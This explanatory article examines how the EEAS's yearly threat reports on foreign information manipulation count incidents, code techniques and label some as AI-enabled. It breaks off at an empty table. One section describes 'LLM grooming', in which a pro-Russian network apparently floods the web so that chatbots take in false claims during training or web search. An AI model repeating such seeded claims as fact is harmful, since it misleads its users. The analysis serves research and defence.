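# How the EEAS FIMI threat reports count AI-enabled incidents and attribute them to state actors

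## What are the EEAS threat reports and what do they count?

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the European Union's diplomatic service, has published a yearly report on foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) since 2023. The EEAS uses this term for attempts by foreign actors to manipulate public debate, for instance through networks of fake accounts or websites that copy the look of real newspapers. Each report is based on incidents that EEAS analysts detected, examined and recorded in a common format. The fourth report, published in March 2026, covers 540 incidents from 2025.

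The EEAS's work on disinformation began with Russia. In March 2015, a year after the annexation of Crimea, the European Council (2015) "stressed the need to challenge Russia's ongoing disinformation campaigns" and asked the High Representative for an action plan on strategic communication by June. The EEAS set up a small team for this purpose, the East StratCom Task Force. The EEAS's *Questions and Answers about the East StratCom Task Force* explains that the team looked for false claims in media that the Russian state controls and finances, and published them in a public database called EUvsDisinfo. By the spring of 2021 the database held more than 11,000 examples. The team catalogued individual claims and described its focus as the message, not the messenger.

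A catalogue of false claims records little about how an operation works, who runs it or which accounts spread it. The EEAS produces its threat reports in response to two EU policy documents. The European Democracy Action Plan, a European Commission policy programme from 2020, called for a common method of collecting evidence on FIMI incidents. The Strategic Compass, the EU's security and defence plan of March 2022, called for a shared data space.

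### How FIMI differs from disinformation

The first EEAS threat report (2023) defined FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. The actors may be states, non-state groups or their proxies, inside or outside their own territory.

Disinformation, in the EU's usage, is verifiably false or misleading information that someone creates and spreads for money or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. The EEAS calls FIMI both narrower and broader than disinformation. It is narrower because it applies only to foreign actors, so the EEAS does not count a national party that spreads disinformation about its opponents. It is broader because the content need not be false. If a foreign agency used a thousand fake accounts to push an accurate crime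 report to German readers, the operation would still be FIMI, because the accounts deceive readers about who is speaking and how many people care.

A 2021 case shows what the analysts look for. A marketing company asked online influencers to present allegations against Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine as their own opinion, without disclosing the payment. A network of fake news and lifestyle websites was already in place to host the allegations. Several influencers made the offer public, which probably kept many people from seeing the campaign. An analyst could recognise the manipulation from the hidden payment and the fake websites, without checking the medical claims.

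This definition fits a foreign-policy service, which has no remit over what citizens say to one another at home. It requires analysts to infer coordination and intent from traces such as posting times, shared domains and copied text, which can often be read in more than one way, whereas a fact-checker compares a claim with the record. EU DisinfoLab (2023), a non-profit that studies disinformation, reads the definition as aimed mainly at political content but wide enough to include manipulation about health, the environment and security.

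Because FIMI is "mostly non-illegal", police and prosecutors can act only when the conduct is itself an offence, such as fraud, illegal financing or cybercrime. Running a website under an invented name, for example, may breach a platform's rules without breaking any law. Against conduct that is legal, governments rely on exposure, sanctions and pressure through the platforms.

### The four reports

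In the first report, a pilot, the EEAS set out a method of analysis, from monitoring known outlets to storing evidence in a shared data format, and tested it on 100 incidents. In the second report, the EEAS (2024) proposed a Response Framework that links the analysis of an incident to possible countermeasures by governments, platforms and civil society, with elections as the test case. The EEAS briefly addressed AI in that report's main findings, describing its use as "minimal but attention-grabbing".

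The third report (EEAS, 2025) maps the digital infrastructure behind the incidents and introduces the FIMI Exposure Matrix, which sorts channels by their connection to a state. The fourth report (EEAS, 2026) adds the FIMI Deterrence Playbook. The Playbook divides an operation into stages, from financing, through acquiring domains and accounts, to publication, and matches them with four instruments: sanctions, law enforcement, digital regulation and resilience-building, which includes public exposure. It is meant to make operations no longer worthwhile for the people who order them.

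| Report | Published | Period covered | Incidents | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | February 2023 | October to December 2022 | 100 | Method of analysis |
| Second | January 2024 | December 2022 to November 2023 | 750 | Response Framework |
| Third | March 2025 | November 2023 to November 2024 | Over 500 | Exposure Matrix |
| Fourth | March 2026 | January to December 2025 | 540 | Deterrence Playbook |

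The incident column cannot be read as a trend because the reporting periods differ in length, two of them include December 2022, and none covers most of the last two months of 2024. In the first two reports, the EEAS warned against drawing conclusions about general trends from its data. In the fourth, it describes the data as a "selective, time-bound sample" and does not claim that it is representative. Yet in the introduction to the same report, it says FIMI attacks are "increasing in frequency, intensity and coordination". The totals alone do not support that statement. They fell from 750 to just over 500 and then rose slightly, and the fall may only reflect what the analysts chose, or had time, to investigate.

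### The vocabulary of the count

The reports use terms that come largely from cybersecurity, and one example can illustrate them. In 2025 the EEAS followed an operation known as Overload, or Matryoshka, which specialises in fake videos. On X and Bluesky it uses two sets of inauthentic accounts. "Seeder" accounts publish a video as an original post, and "amplifier" accounts then reshare it. A hypothetical video from the weeks before Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025 might carry the logo of a Western broadcaster and use a cloned voice to accuse President Maia Sandu of corruption.

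The post that contains the video is an *observable*, a single piece of content that analysts record as a web address or a file. A copy on Bluesky would be another observable. The account that published the post is a *channel*, and so is any website, Telegram group or television station that spreads the video.

*Tactics, techniques and procedures*, or TTPs, describe what the operators did. A tactic is the goal of a step, here to make an accusation look credible. A technique is the means of reaching that goal, here borrowing a broadcaster's identity. A procedure is the particular combination of techniques across the whole operation. Operators tend to reuse combinations that have worked, so a procedure can become distinctive enough to serve as a behavioural fingerprint.

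The EEAS defines an *incident* as an action by one or more threat actors who pursue specific objectives with the intent to deceive, consisting of a combination of observables and TTPs. All the headline figures are counts of incidents. If the analysts recorded an AI-related TTP in the Moldovan example, such as the cloned voice, the incident would also count toward the AI total. Several weeks of similar incidents with a common objective, such as discrediting the Moldovan government before the vote, would form a *campaign*.

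Overload itself is an *information manipulation set* (IMS), the digital footprint of a persistent operation, including the tools, resources and habits that analysts presume to come from one source. The *threat actor* is the state, organisation, group or person behind it. Analysts can know an IMS in great detail without knowing the threat actor. The EEAS describes Overload as aligned with Russia but does not attribute it to anyone. It does name the operators of Doppelgänger, an IMS that imitates outlets such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Point*, as the Social Design Agency and Struktura, both of which are under EU sanctions.

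The numbers depend heavily on the unit counted. The EEAS estimates that Overload alone produced more than 700 videos in 2025, while the worldwide count for all actors was 540 incidents. Either one incident can include many videos or the analysts left many videos out, and quite possibly both. An incident in the fourth report comprises about 80 observables on average, so it is much larger than a single false post. The EUvsDisinfo database had passed 19,500 cases by the end of 2025, but its cases are a different unit from the threat reports' incidents.

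### The 2025 figures and the people who use them

Between 1 January and 31 December 2025, the EEAS detected and analysed 540 incidents, involving about 43,000 observables and 10,500 channels. It recorded AI-related tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) in 147 of the incidents, or 27%, up from 41 incidents a year earlier. It attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It left the remaining 65% unattributed, but said they show signs of coordination with assets linked to Russian or Chinese infrastructure. Ukraine was the most frequent target, with 112 incidents, followed by France with 107, Moldova with 94 and Germany with 71.

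Ministers and their officials are an obvious audience for the reports. Kallas wrote in her foreword that the use of AI tools in FIMI incidents "has increased exponentially" since the previous year, and such a claim from the EU's chief diplomat is likely to be repeated in speeches and budget requests. Sanctions officials work more directly with the evidence. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, must adopt each sanctions listing unanimously, based on attribution, intelligence and diplomatic assessment. According to the fourth report, the EU has listed about 150 people and entities for FIMI activities under its sanctions regime on Ukraine's territorial integrity, more than 50 under the regime on Russia's destabilising activities, and 12 under the Belarus regime.

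Regulators are another group of users. The European Commission and national authorities supervise online platforms under the Digital Services Act, which obliges platforms to address illegal content and systemic risks. The Playbook gives these regulators a part in disrupting the accounts and amplification that operations depend on. In its report on its 2025 activities, the EEAS (2026) also lists contributions to the yearly threat assessment by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and work with the G7 and NATO. The EEAS agreed with VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, to use the IMS as a common framework, partly to make the thresholds for attribution clearer.

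These officials cannot act on a percentage alone, because a sanctions listing must name a person or company and a platform must know which accounts to remove. The totals are probably more useful for setting priorities, such as which state to worry about and how much to spend on detecting AI-generated content, and for judging whether the problem is growing. How useful they are depends heavily on what evidence analysts required before recording a technique or naming a state.

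Press coverage can easily blur these distinctions. The Irish Examiner's *Disinformation by hostile states a 'threat to democracies'* presented the third report's findings as more than 500 "incidents of disinformation by hostile states". That wording treats a count of manipulative behaviour as a count of falsehoods and attributes every incident to a state. It had some basis, since Kallas spoke of "outright lies" at the launch. But the EEAS's summary, *Inside the infrastructure of Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) operations* (2025), described the attributed channels as only the tip of the iceberg, with large covert networks beneath them. Applied to the 2025 count, the same wording would attribute to hostile states about 350 incidents that the EEAS left unattributed.

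## How does online material become one counted incident?

EEAS analysts start from channels they already know. In its first report, the EEAS described a five-step working cycle that begins by mapping the outlets and accounts that a foreign state runs openly and those that researchers have attributed to it. Analysts follow what these channels publish and add a new channel when it behaves suspiciously around the known ones, for instance when an obscure website keeps amplifying the same state outlet.

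This monitoring produces far more material than the team can investigate, so analysts triage it before investigating. They discard whatever falls outside the definition of FIMI and give priority to issues that matter for EU policy and lie within the EEAS's mandate. An analyst then uses open sources to trace where a piece of content first appeared, which channels passed it on and which techniques the operators used. The analyst also archives the evidence, because operators often delete their traces. The team then shares the findings with partners who can react, such as platforms, and stores the coded record in a database. Finally, it looks for patterns across the records and updates the list of channels to monitor.

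In the pilot, the EEAS also considered only incidents in which channels attributed to Russia or China played a significant role in seeding, relaying or amplifying content. Of the 100 incidents, Russian channels took part in 88 and Chinese channels in 17, including five that involved both. An operation run entirely through accounts not attributed to either state would have been excluded, however large it was. The EEAS does not restate this filter in the fourth report, but it either attributes each of the 540 incidents to one of the two states or reports signs of coordination with infrastructure linked to them. The data therefore allow only limited comparison with other states.

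In its second report, the EEAS made the triage more formal by proposing a risk assessment matrix, which scores a possible incident on indicators such as spread, severity and likely consequences. The matrix is meant to reduce reliance on an analyst's subjective impression. However, each organisation designs its own, so two teams could look at the same material and investigate different cases. One suggested indicator is whether the incident repeats a known attack pattern, which probably favours investigating operations that analysts can already recognise.

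The EEAS tells analysts to investigate an incident by answering the questions of the ABCDE framework, a checklist by the researcher James Pamment. The letters stand for actor, behaviour, content, degree (how far the material spread and to whom) and effect. In 2023 the EEAS also began to record systematically whether an incident was connected to an event such as a summit, an election or an earthquake. It linked 160 of that year's 750 incidents (21%) to events. For 2025 the EEAS reports that events triggered nearly half of the incidents. The share may have risen because operators became more opportunistic, or because analysts watched elections more closely and became more used to recording the connection.

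### Labels and records

Analysts label behaviour using DISARM, a public catalogue of manipulation techniques that the DISARM Foundation maintains. It divides an operation into four phases: planning, preparation, execution and assessment. Each phase contains tactics, and each tactic contains numbered techniques. In early 2023 the catalogue had more than a hundred techniques, which its creators had drawn from published investigations by civil society groups.

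In the pilot, the EEAS recorded 308 occurrences of 72 different techniques, or about three per incident. Two thirds of them belonged to the preparation phase, and image and video production were the most frequent. This distribution partly reflects what outsiders can see, since they can find a finished video online but not a planning meeting.

Some labels describe a purpose that the analyst has to infer. DISARM has codes for "dismiss" (T0075), or pushing back against criticism; "distort" (T0076), or twisting the framing of events; and "divide" (T0079), or widening conflict between groups. In the pilot, the EEAS used these words for an incident's "presumed objective". In the fourth report, it cites them as DISARM techniques and finds that Russia tends to distort and divide, while China tends to dismiss. Analysts can open a link to confirm that a video exists, but that doesn't show whether its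 makers wanted to divide people or only to distort a story.

The EEAS acknowledged a related weakness in 2023, writing that DISARM would need continuous work on the precision of its definitions and on "the reliability of measuring" for the comparative study of trends. Comparing counts of techniques from year to year is a study of that kind, so the caveat applies to every TTP total in the later reports.

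Analysts store the result in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a data format from cybersecurity. A STIX record consists of objects, such as a threat actor or a location, and relationships between them, such as "targets". The EEAS added objects for channels, events, languages and narratives, which the standard lacked. A common format lets organisations exchange records and contribute fragments of a case, such as a newly spotted technique. The EEAS encoded all 540 incidents of 2025 in STIX. Analysts still have to decide what belongs in an incident, because the format only standardises how they record it.

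### A worked example from Moldova

Storm-1516 is a Russia-aligned information manipulation set that the EEAS does not attribute to any actor. It places videos on fake websites, usually fictional news outlets, and in 2025 it relied more on a network of contracted influencers to spread them. The EEAS reports that the operation also began to produce material offline, including footage of polling stations used around the Moldovan elections.

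The table illustrates how an analyst might encode one such video. It is not an EEAS record, and the number of posts, the languages, the target and the response are invented. The object types come from the list the EEAS published in 2023. That list includes the relationship "targets" and describes channels as publishing observables. The other relationships are worded for readability.

| STIX object | Content in the illustration | Relationship |
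|---|---|---|
| Incident | Staged polling-station video, September 2025; presumed objective "distort" | Contains the observables |
| Observable (5) | One page on a fictional news site, three posts on X, one Telegram post | Belongs to the incident |
| Channel (5) | The website, three influencer accounts, one Telegram channel | Publishes an observable |
| Attack pattern (3) | Developing video content; creating a fictional news outlet; cross-posting between platforms | The incident uses it |
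| Identity (2) | Moldova; its election commission | The incident targets it |
| Event | Parliamentary election of 28 September 2025 | Provides the context |
| Narrative | The authorities are rigging the vote | The observables carry it |
| Language (2) | English, French | The observables use it |
| Vulnerability | Existing distrust of the vote count | The incident exploits it |
| Course of action | Public denial by the commission | Responds to the incident |
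| Threat actor | Left empty | Would be responsible for the incident |

"Attack pattern" is the STIX name for a TTP. The threat actor entry stays empty because the EEAS treats Storm-1516 as unattributed. The 2023 list has no separate object for an information manipulation set, but an analyst could still name Storm-1516 in the incident's description.

This record would add one incident, five observables and up to five channels to the yearly totals, with fewer channels if some of the accounts had already appeared in other incidents. It could also count for more than one target. The 15 most targeted countries of 2025 have 599 entries between them in the EEAS data, more than the total number of incidents.

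Another analyst could reasonably have filled in several of these entries differently. They might choose "divide" as the objective, because the video sets voters against the authorities. If they also stored 200 posts by accounts that reshared the video, the incident would have 205 observables but still count once. If the same footage reappeared a week later on another fictional site with a new caption, the analyst could extend the existing record or open a new one.

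### Where one incident ends

The average number of observables per incident rose from about ten in the pilot (993 across 100 incidents) to about 80 in the 2025 data. The one large incident the EEAS singles out in the pilot had 51, excluding retweets and similar reposts. Operations may have become bigger, and analysts may also have collected more of each one or grouped more material together. The EEAS does not say in the fourth report whether it now counts reposts, and it gives no typical range, so a few very large incidents could account for much of the average.

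According to the EEAS, 88% of the 2025 material was on X. Without X, roughly 5,200 of the 43,000 observables would remain, or just under ten per incident. That is close to the pilot's average, even though the pilot included Twitter, as X was then called. Most of the increase therefore seems to consist of X posts, which networks of fake accounts can produce in large numbers at almost no cost.

Portal Kombat, a Russia-aligned network also known as Pravda, consists of websites that pose as news aggregators. The EEAS estimates that it published around 10,000 articles a day across 101 sites in 2025. At that rate, it would exceed the year's total of 43,000 observables in five days, so the EEAS can have recorded only a small fraction of the articles. It also couldn't sensibly treat each article as an incident, because the network would then outnumber all other operations several thousand times over.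 But if analysts treated the network's whole output as one continuous action, it would count as one incident, the same as a single staged video.

In the EEAS reports, an incident normally seems to be one piece of content together with its spread. The definition requires an action with "specific objectives", but a campaign also has a unified objective, so the objective alone cannot show whether related posts form one incident or several. The second report describes a simplified case in which a forged document appears on a new website, fake accounts link to it, aggregator accounts reshare the links and more established sites finally report on the "discussion". The entire chain is one case. The pilot's timing is consistent with this reading, as the median incident lasted 37 hours from the first publication to the last relevant push.

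Other examples from the pilot fit less well. After the explosion on the Kerch Strait bridge in October 2022, Russian channels alleged that NATO and British intelligence were involved. The EEAS describes this as a series of incidents, although the accusation stayed much the same. It also notes that some new incidents continued earlier ones or recycled old content. About 13% of the pilot's observables predated the collection period. Analysts evidently open a new record for some continuations, but the EEAS does not explain how long the pause or how large the change in content must be.

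Neither the first nor the fourth EEAS report gives a rule for splitting or merging incidents. The EEAS also reports no test of agreement between coders, the usual way to check a classification that depends on judgment. In such a test, two analysts separately code the same raw material. Researchers then compare where the analysts drew the boundaries between incidents, followed by which labels they assigned.

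Percentage agreement can overstate how consistently analysts label incidents. Suppose two analysts each find a certain technique in 10% of incidents and agree in 90% of cases. If both had assigned the label at random at that rate, they would still have agreed in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both would usually leave it out. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Many researchers would consider that too low to draw firm conclusions.

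Without a published test, an outsider cannot know how much the total would change if a different team coded the same material. The coding may still be sound, since the analysts work in one organisation with a shared method and may well check each other's records. The shares for AI-related techniques, Russia and China are all percentages of incidents, so elections would weigh more heavily in these figures if analysts split election operations into many incidents and grouped routine propaganda into a few large ones.

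Incident boundaries also affect the network maps. In the fourth report, the EEAS connects two channels on its map when they appear in the same incident. An incident with 20 channels produces 190 connections, because each channel pairs with the other 19. Two separate incidents of that size with no channel in common produce 380. If an analyst merged them into one incident with 40 channels, the map would show 780 connections, even though the operation hadn't changed. According to the EEAS's *Dismantling the Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) house of cards*, the public can explore these networks in an online tool, the FIMI Explorer. To check the boundaries, a researcher would need the list of incidents with the observables in each.

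### What the monitoring misses

The data include only what the EEAS could see. In a footnote to the fourth report, the EEAS says that it does not cover all regions or languages and that the report reflects only a limited portion of threat actors' activities. The report counts 112 incidents against Ukraine and 11 against Spain, but such a gap depends on where analysts looked as well as on what the operators did. The EEAS limits its country ranking to its "monitoring perimeter".

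The concentration on X has a similar explanation. The EEAS gives three reasons for the 88%: networks of coordinated fake accounts operate there, new accounts are easy to create, and researchers can get data from X more easily than from most other large platforms. The published figures do not show how much of the 88% reflects operators' use of X and how much reflects researchers' easier access to its data. In 2023 the EEAS counted more uses of Telegram (496) than of X (452), but it was counting channel activity rather than pieces of content, so the two years are not directly comparable.

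Restricted access to data can leave many accounts out of the EEAS's count, as a case from Moldova suggests. The EEAS mentions in its chapter on deterrence that in September 2025 TikTok acted against more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts that were active during the country's elections. TikTok, which has full access to its own systems, found more accounts around that one election than the 10,500 channels the EEAS counted across all countries and platforms in the whole year.

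The bias towards X affects the count of observables more than the count of incidents, because an incident with one Telegram post and 200 posts on X counts once, as does an incident with only Telegram posts. Operations that take place mainly on closed platforms, in private groups or in languages that the team does not monitor could distort the incident count more, because they may never be recorded as incidents.

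The EEAS is open about most of this. It calls its data a selective sample and warns in the fourth report that the trends it identifies are not exhaustive and that the focus and scope of its monitoring shape the analysis. Other statements are less careful. A summary of the third report on the EEAS website states that over 500 incidents "took place across 2024", as if the analysts had counted every incident. On the same page as the disclaimer in the fourth report, the EEAS repeats that attacks have become more frequent and intense.

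Some evidence in the fourth report does point to growth, but only in individual major operations. The EEAS found that Storm-1516's sources almost doubled their output compared with 2024, that Portal Kombat published more, and that Overload became significantly more active. Paperwall, a network of fake news sites aligned with China, added 108 domains, while Doppelgänger remained stable or declined slightly. These findings are more persuasive than the total because analysts can follow the same network in both years and count its videos or websites directly.

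To make a claim about attacks in general, the EEAS would have to monitor the same channels and languages with the same effort in both years, and draw the boundaries of an incident in the same way. When the number of cases almost doubled in 2023, for example, the EEAS attributed the increase largely to its new framework, which had made detection more targeted. A general claim would also need a measure of intensity, which the fourth report does not define.

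## What makes an incident count as AI-enabled?

The EEAS writes in its chapter on AI that 27% of the 2025 incidents "involved AI-related TTPs", and in its introduction that one in four incidents involved "the use of AI tools to produce or distribute content". Both statements probably refer to the same 147 incidents, but the first wording is broader. An attempt to corrupt the data that a chatbot learns from is related to AI even if people wrote all the text, but it fits the second wording only if the operators used an AI tool themselves.

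Neither wording sets a minimum amount of AI, and the EEAS publishes no coding rule for the label. An incident probably receives the label if its record includes at least one AI technique. The data format supports this inference. In STIX, an analyst either links an incident to one of the DISARM Foundation's techniques or does not, and the link alone does not record how much of the material came from an AI tool.

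If the label works this way, very different operations count the same. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026), a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, describes more than 300 accounts and other assets that posted video and audio with recurring AI personas or deepfakes of public figures. If an analyst recorded this operation as one incident, it would add one to the AI total. A hoax written and filmed entirely by people would also add one if the website that hosted it had an AI-made logo. An average incident has roughly 80 observables, and AI use in one of them could be enough for the whole incident to count.

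The lower limit is just as unclear for a single video. The EEAS writes of videos "ranging from AI-assisted to fully generated". Many ordinary editing programs now use AI to remove noise or add subtitles, so almost any recent video could be called AI-assisted. Analysts presumably ignore such uses, but the EEAS does not say how much AI use they require before they count a video.

Other organisations have already misread the label. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations With AI, New Report Shows* limits it to "AI-generated text, synthetic audio, or manipulated video", which leaves out images, translation and distribution. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service applies the label too broadly in its summary, *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU's Information Space* (2026), which describes all 540 incidents as "involving artificial intelligence", almost four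 times the actual figure.

### The categories and their codes

An EEAS diagram on AI in FIMI lists three categories of content creation and three of large-scale distribution, but does not assign them DISARM codes. The table matches each category to the closest techniques in the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Techniques*, using the code numbers as of August 2025.

| EEAS category | Examples in the EEAS diagram | Closest DISARM techniques | AI required? |
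|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Articles, posts, comments | T0085.001 AI-generated text | Yes |
| Synthetic audio and video | Impersonation, voice cloning | T0088.001 AI-generated audio; T0087.001 AI-generated video | Yes |
| Synthetic images | Photos, infographics, cartoons | T0086.002 AI-generated images; T0145.002 AI-generated account imagery | Yes |
| Networks of inauthentic accounts | Bot accounts, fake personas | T0146.007 automated account; T0049.003 bots that repost automatically | No |
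| Mass production | Content adapted, replicated or copied and pasted | T0049 flooding the information space; T0084.001 repeated copying of a text | No |
| Translation | The same content in many languages | T0085.008 machine-translated text | Depends on the definition of AI |

The three content categories are fairly clear. Under generated text, the EEAS mentions the Russian media brand RRN, which together with its sister sites published an estimated 15 articles a week. Many were AI-generated, and people affiliated with a Moscow university wrote others. Under images, the EEAS describes accounts that shared AI pictures of German landscapes in chaos before the German election. It also found that Spamouflage, a China-aligned network of fake accounts, posted at least 50 AI-generated cartoons that portrayed the EU as subordinate to the United States. Spamouflage also made AI-assisted videos that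 impersonate dissidents.

The distribution categories are harder to apply, because operators ran bots and pasted the same message into hundreds of posts long before they had language models. The DISARM Foundation defines automated reposting as the use of "automated means, such as artificial intelligence or social media bots", so the code covers both AI and bots. The EEAS diagram also includes content that operators "simply" copied and pasted. Perhaps analysts apply the AI label to such an incident only if they also find AI-generated content in it. If they apply it to the automation alone, the 147 incidents include some that a simple script could have produced. The EEAS does not break the figure down by category, so readers cannot tell which approach the analysts took.

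Only some coding disagreements change the total of AI-enabled incidents. The DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0145.002* distinguishes AI-generated pictures that convey a narrative from those that illustrate a profile. If an analyst confuses those two codes, the incident still counts as AI-enabled. But the total depends on whether an analyst codes a doctored video as AI-generated (T0087.001) or as a "cheap fake" (T0087.002), which is footage cut, slowed down or sped up with ordinary software.

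A case from Lithuania shows that a list of technique codes can omit the use of AI. *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*, by the disinformation research organisation Debunk.org, describes a fake journalist who interviewed candidates before the country's 2024 presidential election. The operators translated the interviews with AI, dubbed them into Lithuanian and posted them on a Belarusian YouTube channel. Debunk.org identified at least 11 techniques. Its summary names five, including "cheap fakes", but none is an AI code, so a count of AI incidents based on those five would miss the case.

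DISARM's codes also change over time. Debunk.org notes that the current version, 1.6.1, has 391 techniques and no longer includes some codes that Debunk.org used in older reports. It recommends that analysts always state which version they used. The EEAS links to individual DISARM pages but does not name a version for its AI count.

### What counts as evidence of AI use

The strongest evidence is material that the tools leave behind. The EEAS reports that error messages and AI prompts appeared on the web pages of a network called Falsos Amigos. Some favicons, the small icons in a browser tab, still had the prompt for the image generator Dall-E in their file names. A person who writes an article or draws an icon by hand has no reason to leave such text. These traces can also be clues to who runs a network. But each one is direct evidence only for the item it came with, so a prompt in an icon's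 file name does not show that AI wrote the articles.

Visible flaws are weaker evidence and become less useful as the tools improve. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025), a study by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, gives the example of faces from ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com, a website that appeared in 2019. Operators widely used these faces as profile pictures until researchers learned to recognise their typical errors. Two specialists from the human-rights group WITNESS warn in GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year* that synthetic media will only become more realistic. An analyst who relies on visible errors will therefore find mostly old or careless fakes. The EEAS notes that average viewers can easily recognise the AI videos of Storm-1516 and Overload as inauthentic, which also makes the videos easy to code as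 AI-enabled.

The EEAS found that both operations had moved from generic AI voiceovers to imitations of particular people's voices. If the operators reused footage of a real interview, an analyst can prove the audio is fake by finding the original and showing that the person said something else. This doesn't prove that AI produced the audio, since a good human impersonator could also have recorded it, but cloning is the likelier explanation when the same operation produces hundreds of videos in several voices and languages.

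Timing is evidence of automation, but it supports a finding of AI use only in combination with other evidence. If a website publishes hundreds of articles in an hour, or a translation appears almost at the same moment as the original, a person probably did not do the work by hand. But a simple program can copy articles from a news feed, send them through a translation service and publish the results without using a language model.

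Analysts can also run texts through detection software. Debunk.org did this for Sprinter, a group of pro-Kremlin accounts on X. One account posted between 140 and 533 times a day. A detector from Pangram Labs flagged at least 60 of the network's posts as AI-generated, and Debunk.org recorded this under code T0085.001. It advises analysts to keep the evidence next to each code so that others can check it. The EEAS does not publish its records with the evidence next to each code, so outsiders cannot see whether an AI code is based on a leftover prompt, a detector score or an analyst's impression.

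### Three hard cases

Falsos Amigos is the clearest of the three. Graphika's *Falsos Amigos*, published in August 2025, describes a network of 11 domains and 16 social media accounts that republished articles from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. The network posted in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. Graphika concluded that the operators "almost certainly" used AI to translate and summarise the articles, and that they also used it for the logos. The prompts and error messages on the pages are very strong evidence for this conclusion. An incident that contains one of those pages is AI-enabled under either of the EEAS's wordings.

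Even here, analysts need a rule for incidents without such traces. An incident might be built around one Falsos Amigos article that reads like a normal news report and contains no leftover prompt. Analysts could reasonably label it AI-enabled because the network is known to use AI, or leave the label out because nothing in the article proves it. The first approach could add many incidents to a year's AI-enabled total, especially for networks that publish constantly. The EEAS does not explain which approach it takes.

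Paperwall, the China-aligned network of fake news sites, is a more doubtful case. In 2025 it expanded to 40 more countries and 15 more languages, partly with articles translated from Russian sources. The EEAS gives three signs of automation. The translations often appeared within hours of the original, they were poor, and some pages still contained text from the source, such as the titles of linked articles. The EEAS also says there is "no clear evidence" that the operators used large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Yet the network is one of three examples in its section on how China uses AI.

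DISARM does not settle whether machine translation counts as AI. The DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0085.001*, the page on AI-generated text, tells analysts to use the translation code "when AI has been used" to translate a text. The translation code's own page, *Technique T0085.008*, covers "machine translation tools, such as AI", which is broader. Google Translate has used neural networks since 2016, so most machine translation is AI in a technical sense. If the EEAS treats every incident with this code as AI-related, Paperwall counts, and so does any operation that pastes its posts into a free translation website. If it requires evidence of an LLM, Paperwall's translations alone are not enough. The second rule is closer to what most readers now mean by AI, but it would exclude a tool that gives operators much the same advantage.

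Portal Kombat, the pro-Russian network of supposed news aggregators, is suspected of targeting AI. In *LLM Grooming*, Danet (2025) defines this tactic as the large-scale contamination of training data with biased or deceptive content. The attacker puts large amounts of such content on public web pages and waits for developers to collect them, whereas in classical data poisoning the attacker corrupts a dataset that developers have selected. The false claims can reach a chatbot during training, or later, when it searches the web to answer a question.

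The evidence that Portal Kombat intends to groom LLMs is indirect. When EU DisinfoLab announced a discussion of the case, it wrote that the network "appears to have mass-seeded LLMs". The EEAS writes in its chapter on AI that the network "is suspected" of grooming them. In her foreword, Kallas writes without qualification that operators are grooming LLMs. The volume of articles is consistent with that aim, but also with an attempt to fill search results or to impress whoever pays for the websites.

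Portal Kombat also shows why the difference between the EEAS's two wordings matters. Grooming is an "AI-related" technique, but operators can do it without using AI tools to produce or distribute anything. In DISARM, an analyst could record it as flooding (T0049) or as information pollution (T0049.008), which applies when operators flood a source to ruin it. The DISARM Foundation tells analysts to infer the motive and to use T0049 if they cannot. Neither code mentions AI. If the EEAS nevertheless counted suspected grooming, the effect could be large, because Portal Kombat's websites are among the larger nodes on its network map, where a node's size reflects how many incidents the channel took part in.

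### How detection errors change the count

Detectors of AI-written text now perform quite well in tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and one open-source model. The best, Pangram, had near-zero error rates in both directions, even on very short passages. Some people can also identify AI-written text accurately. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked annotators to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were AI-generated. The majority vote of five experienced ChatGPT users was wrong for only one article.

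These results probably overstate how well analysts can identify AI text in influence operations. The articles in the second test were in English, but operators publish in dozens of languages and often translate or rewrite human texts. If a Russian journalist wrote an article, a model translated it and an editor shortened it, there may be no correct answer to whether it is AI text. Text from newer models may also be harder to detect than the text in the tests. The EEAS conceded in its third report that AI-generated text was hard to confirm.

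Tools for detecting fake images, audio and video have done worse on real material than on older benchmarks. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) collected deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024 and tested existing detectors on them. It scored them by area under the curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC of open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images compared with older benchmarks. After such a fall, a nearly perfect detector would be close to guessing. Commercial tools did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

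A missed case lowers the EEAS's count and a false alarm raises it. Because one AI technique is enough for the label, an incident's size affects the chance of both errors. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts and an analyst runs it on an incident of 80 posts, all written by people. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%, compared with about 10% for ten posts. Many posts in an incident are copies of each other, so the real risk is lower, but one flagged post is still not enough reason to label a large incident AI-enabled. Size also makes misses less likely, because if an incident combines AI text, a cloned voice and synthetic profile pictures, the analyst only has to recognise one of them.

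If the error rates are known, we can calculate the true number of AI-enabled incidents, *A*. Let *s* be the share of these that analysts recognise, and *f* the share of other incidents that they mistakenly label as AI-enabled. Analysts will then record *sA* + *f*(540 − *A*) incidents as AI-enabled. Setting this equal to the recorded 147 gives *A* = (147 − 540*f*) / (*s* − *f*).

| Assumed share recognised (*s*) | Assumed share labelled by mistake (*f*) | True number of AI-enabled incidents (*A*) |
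|---|---|---|
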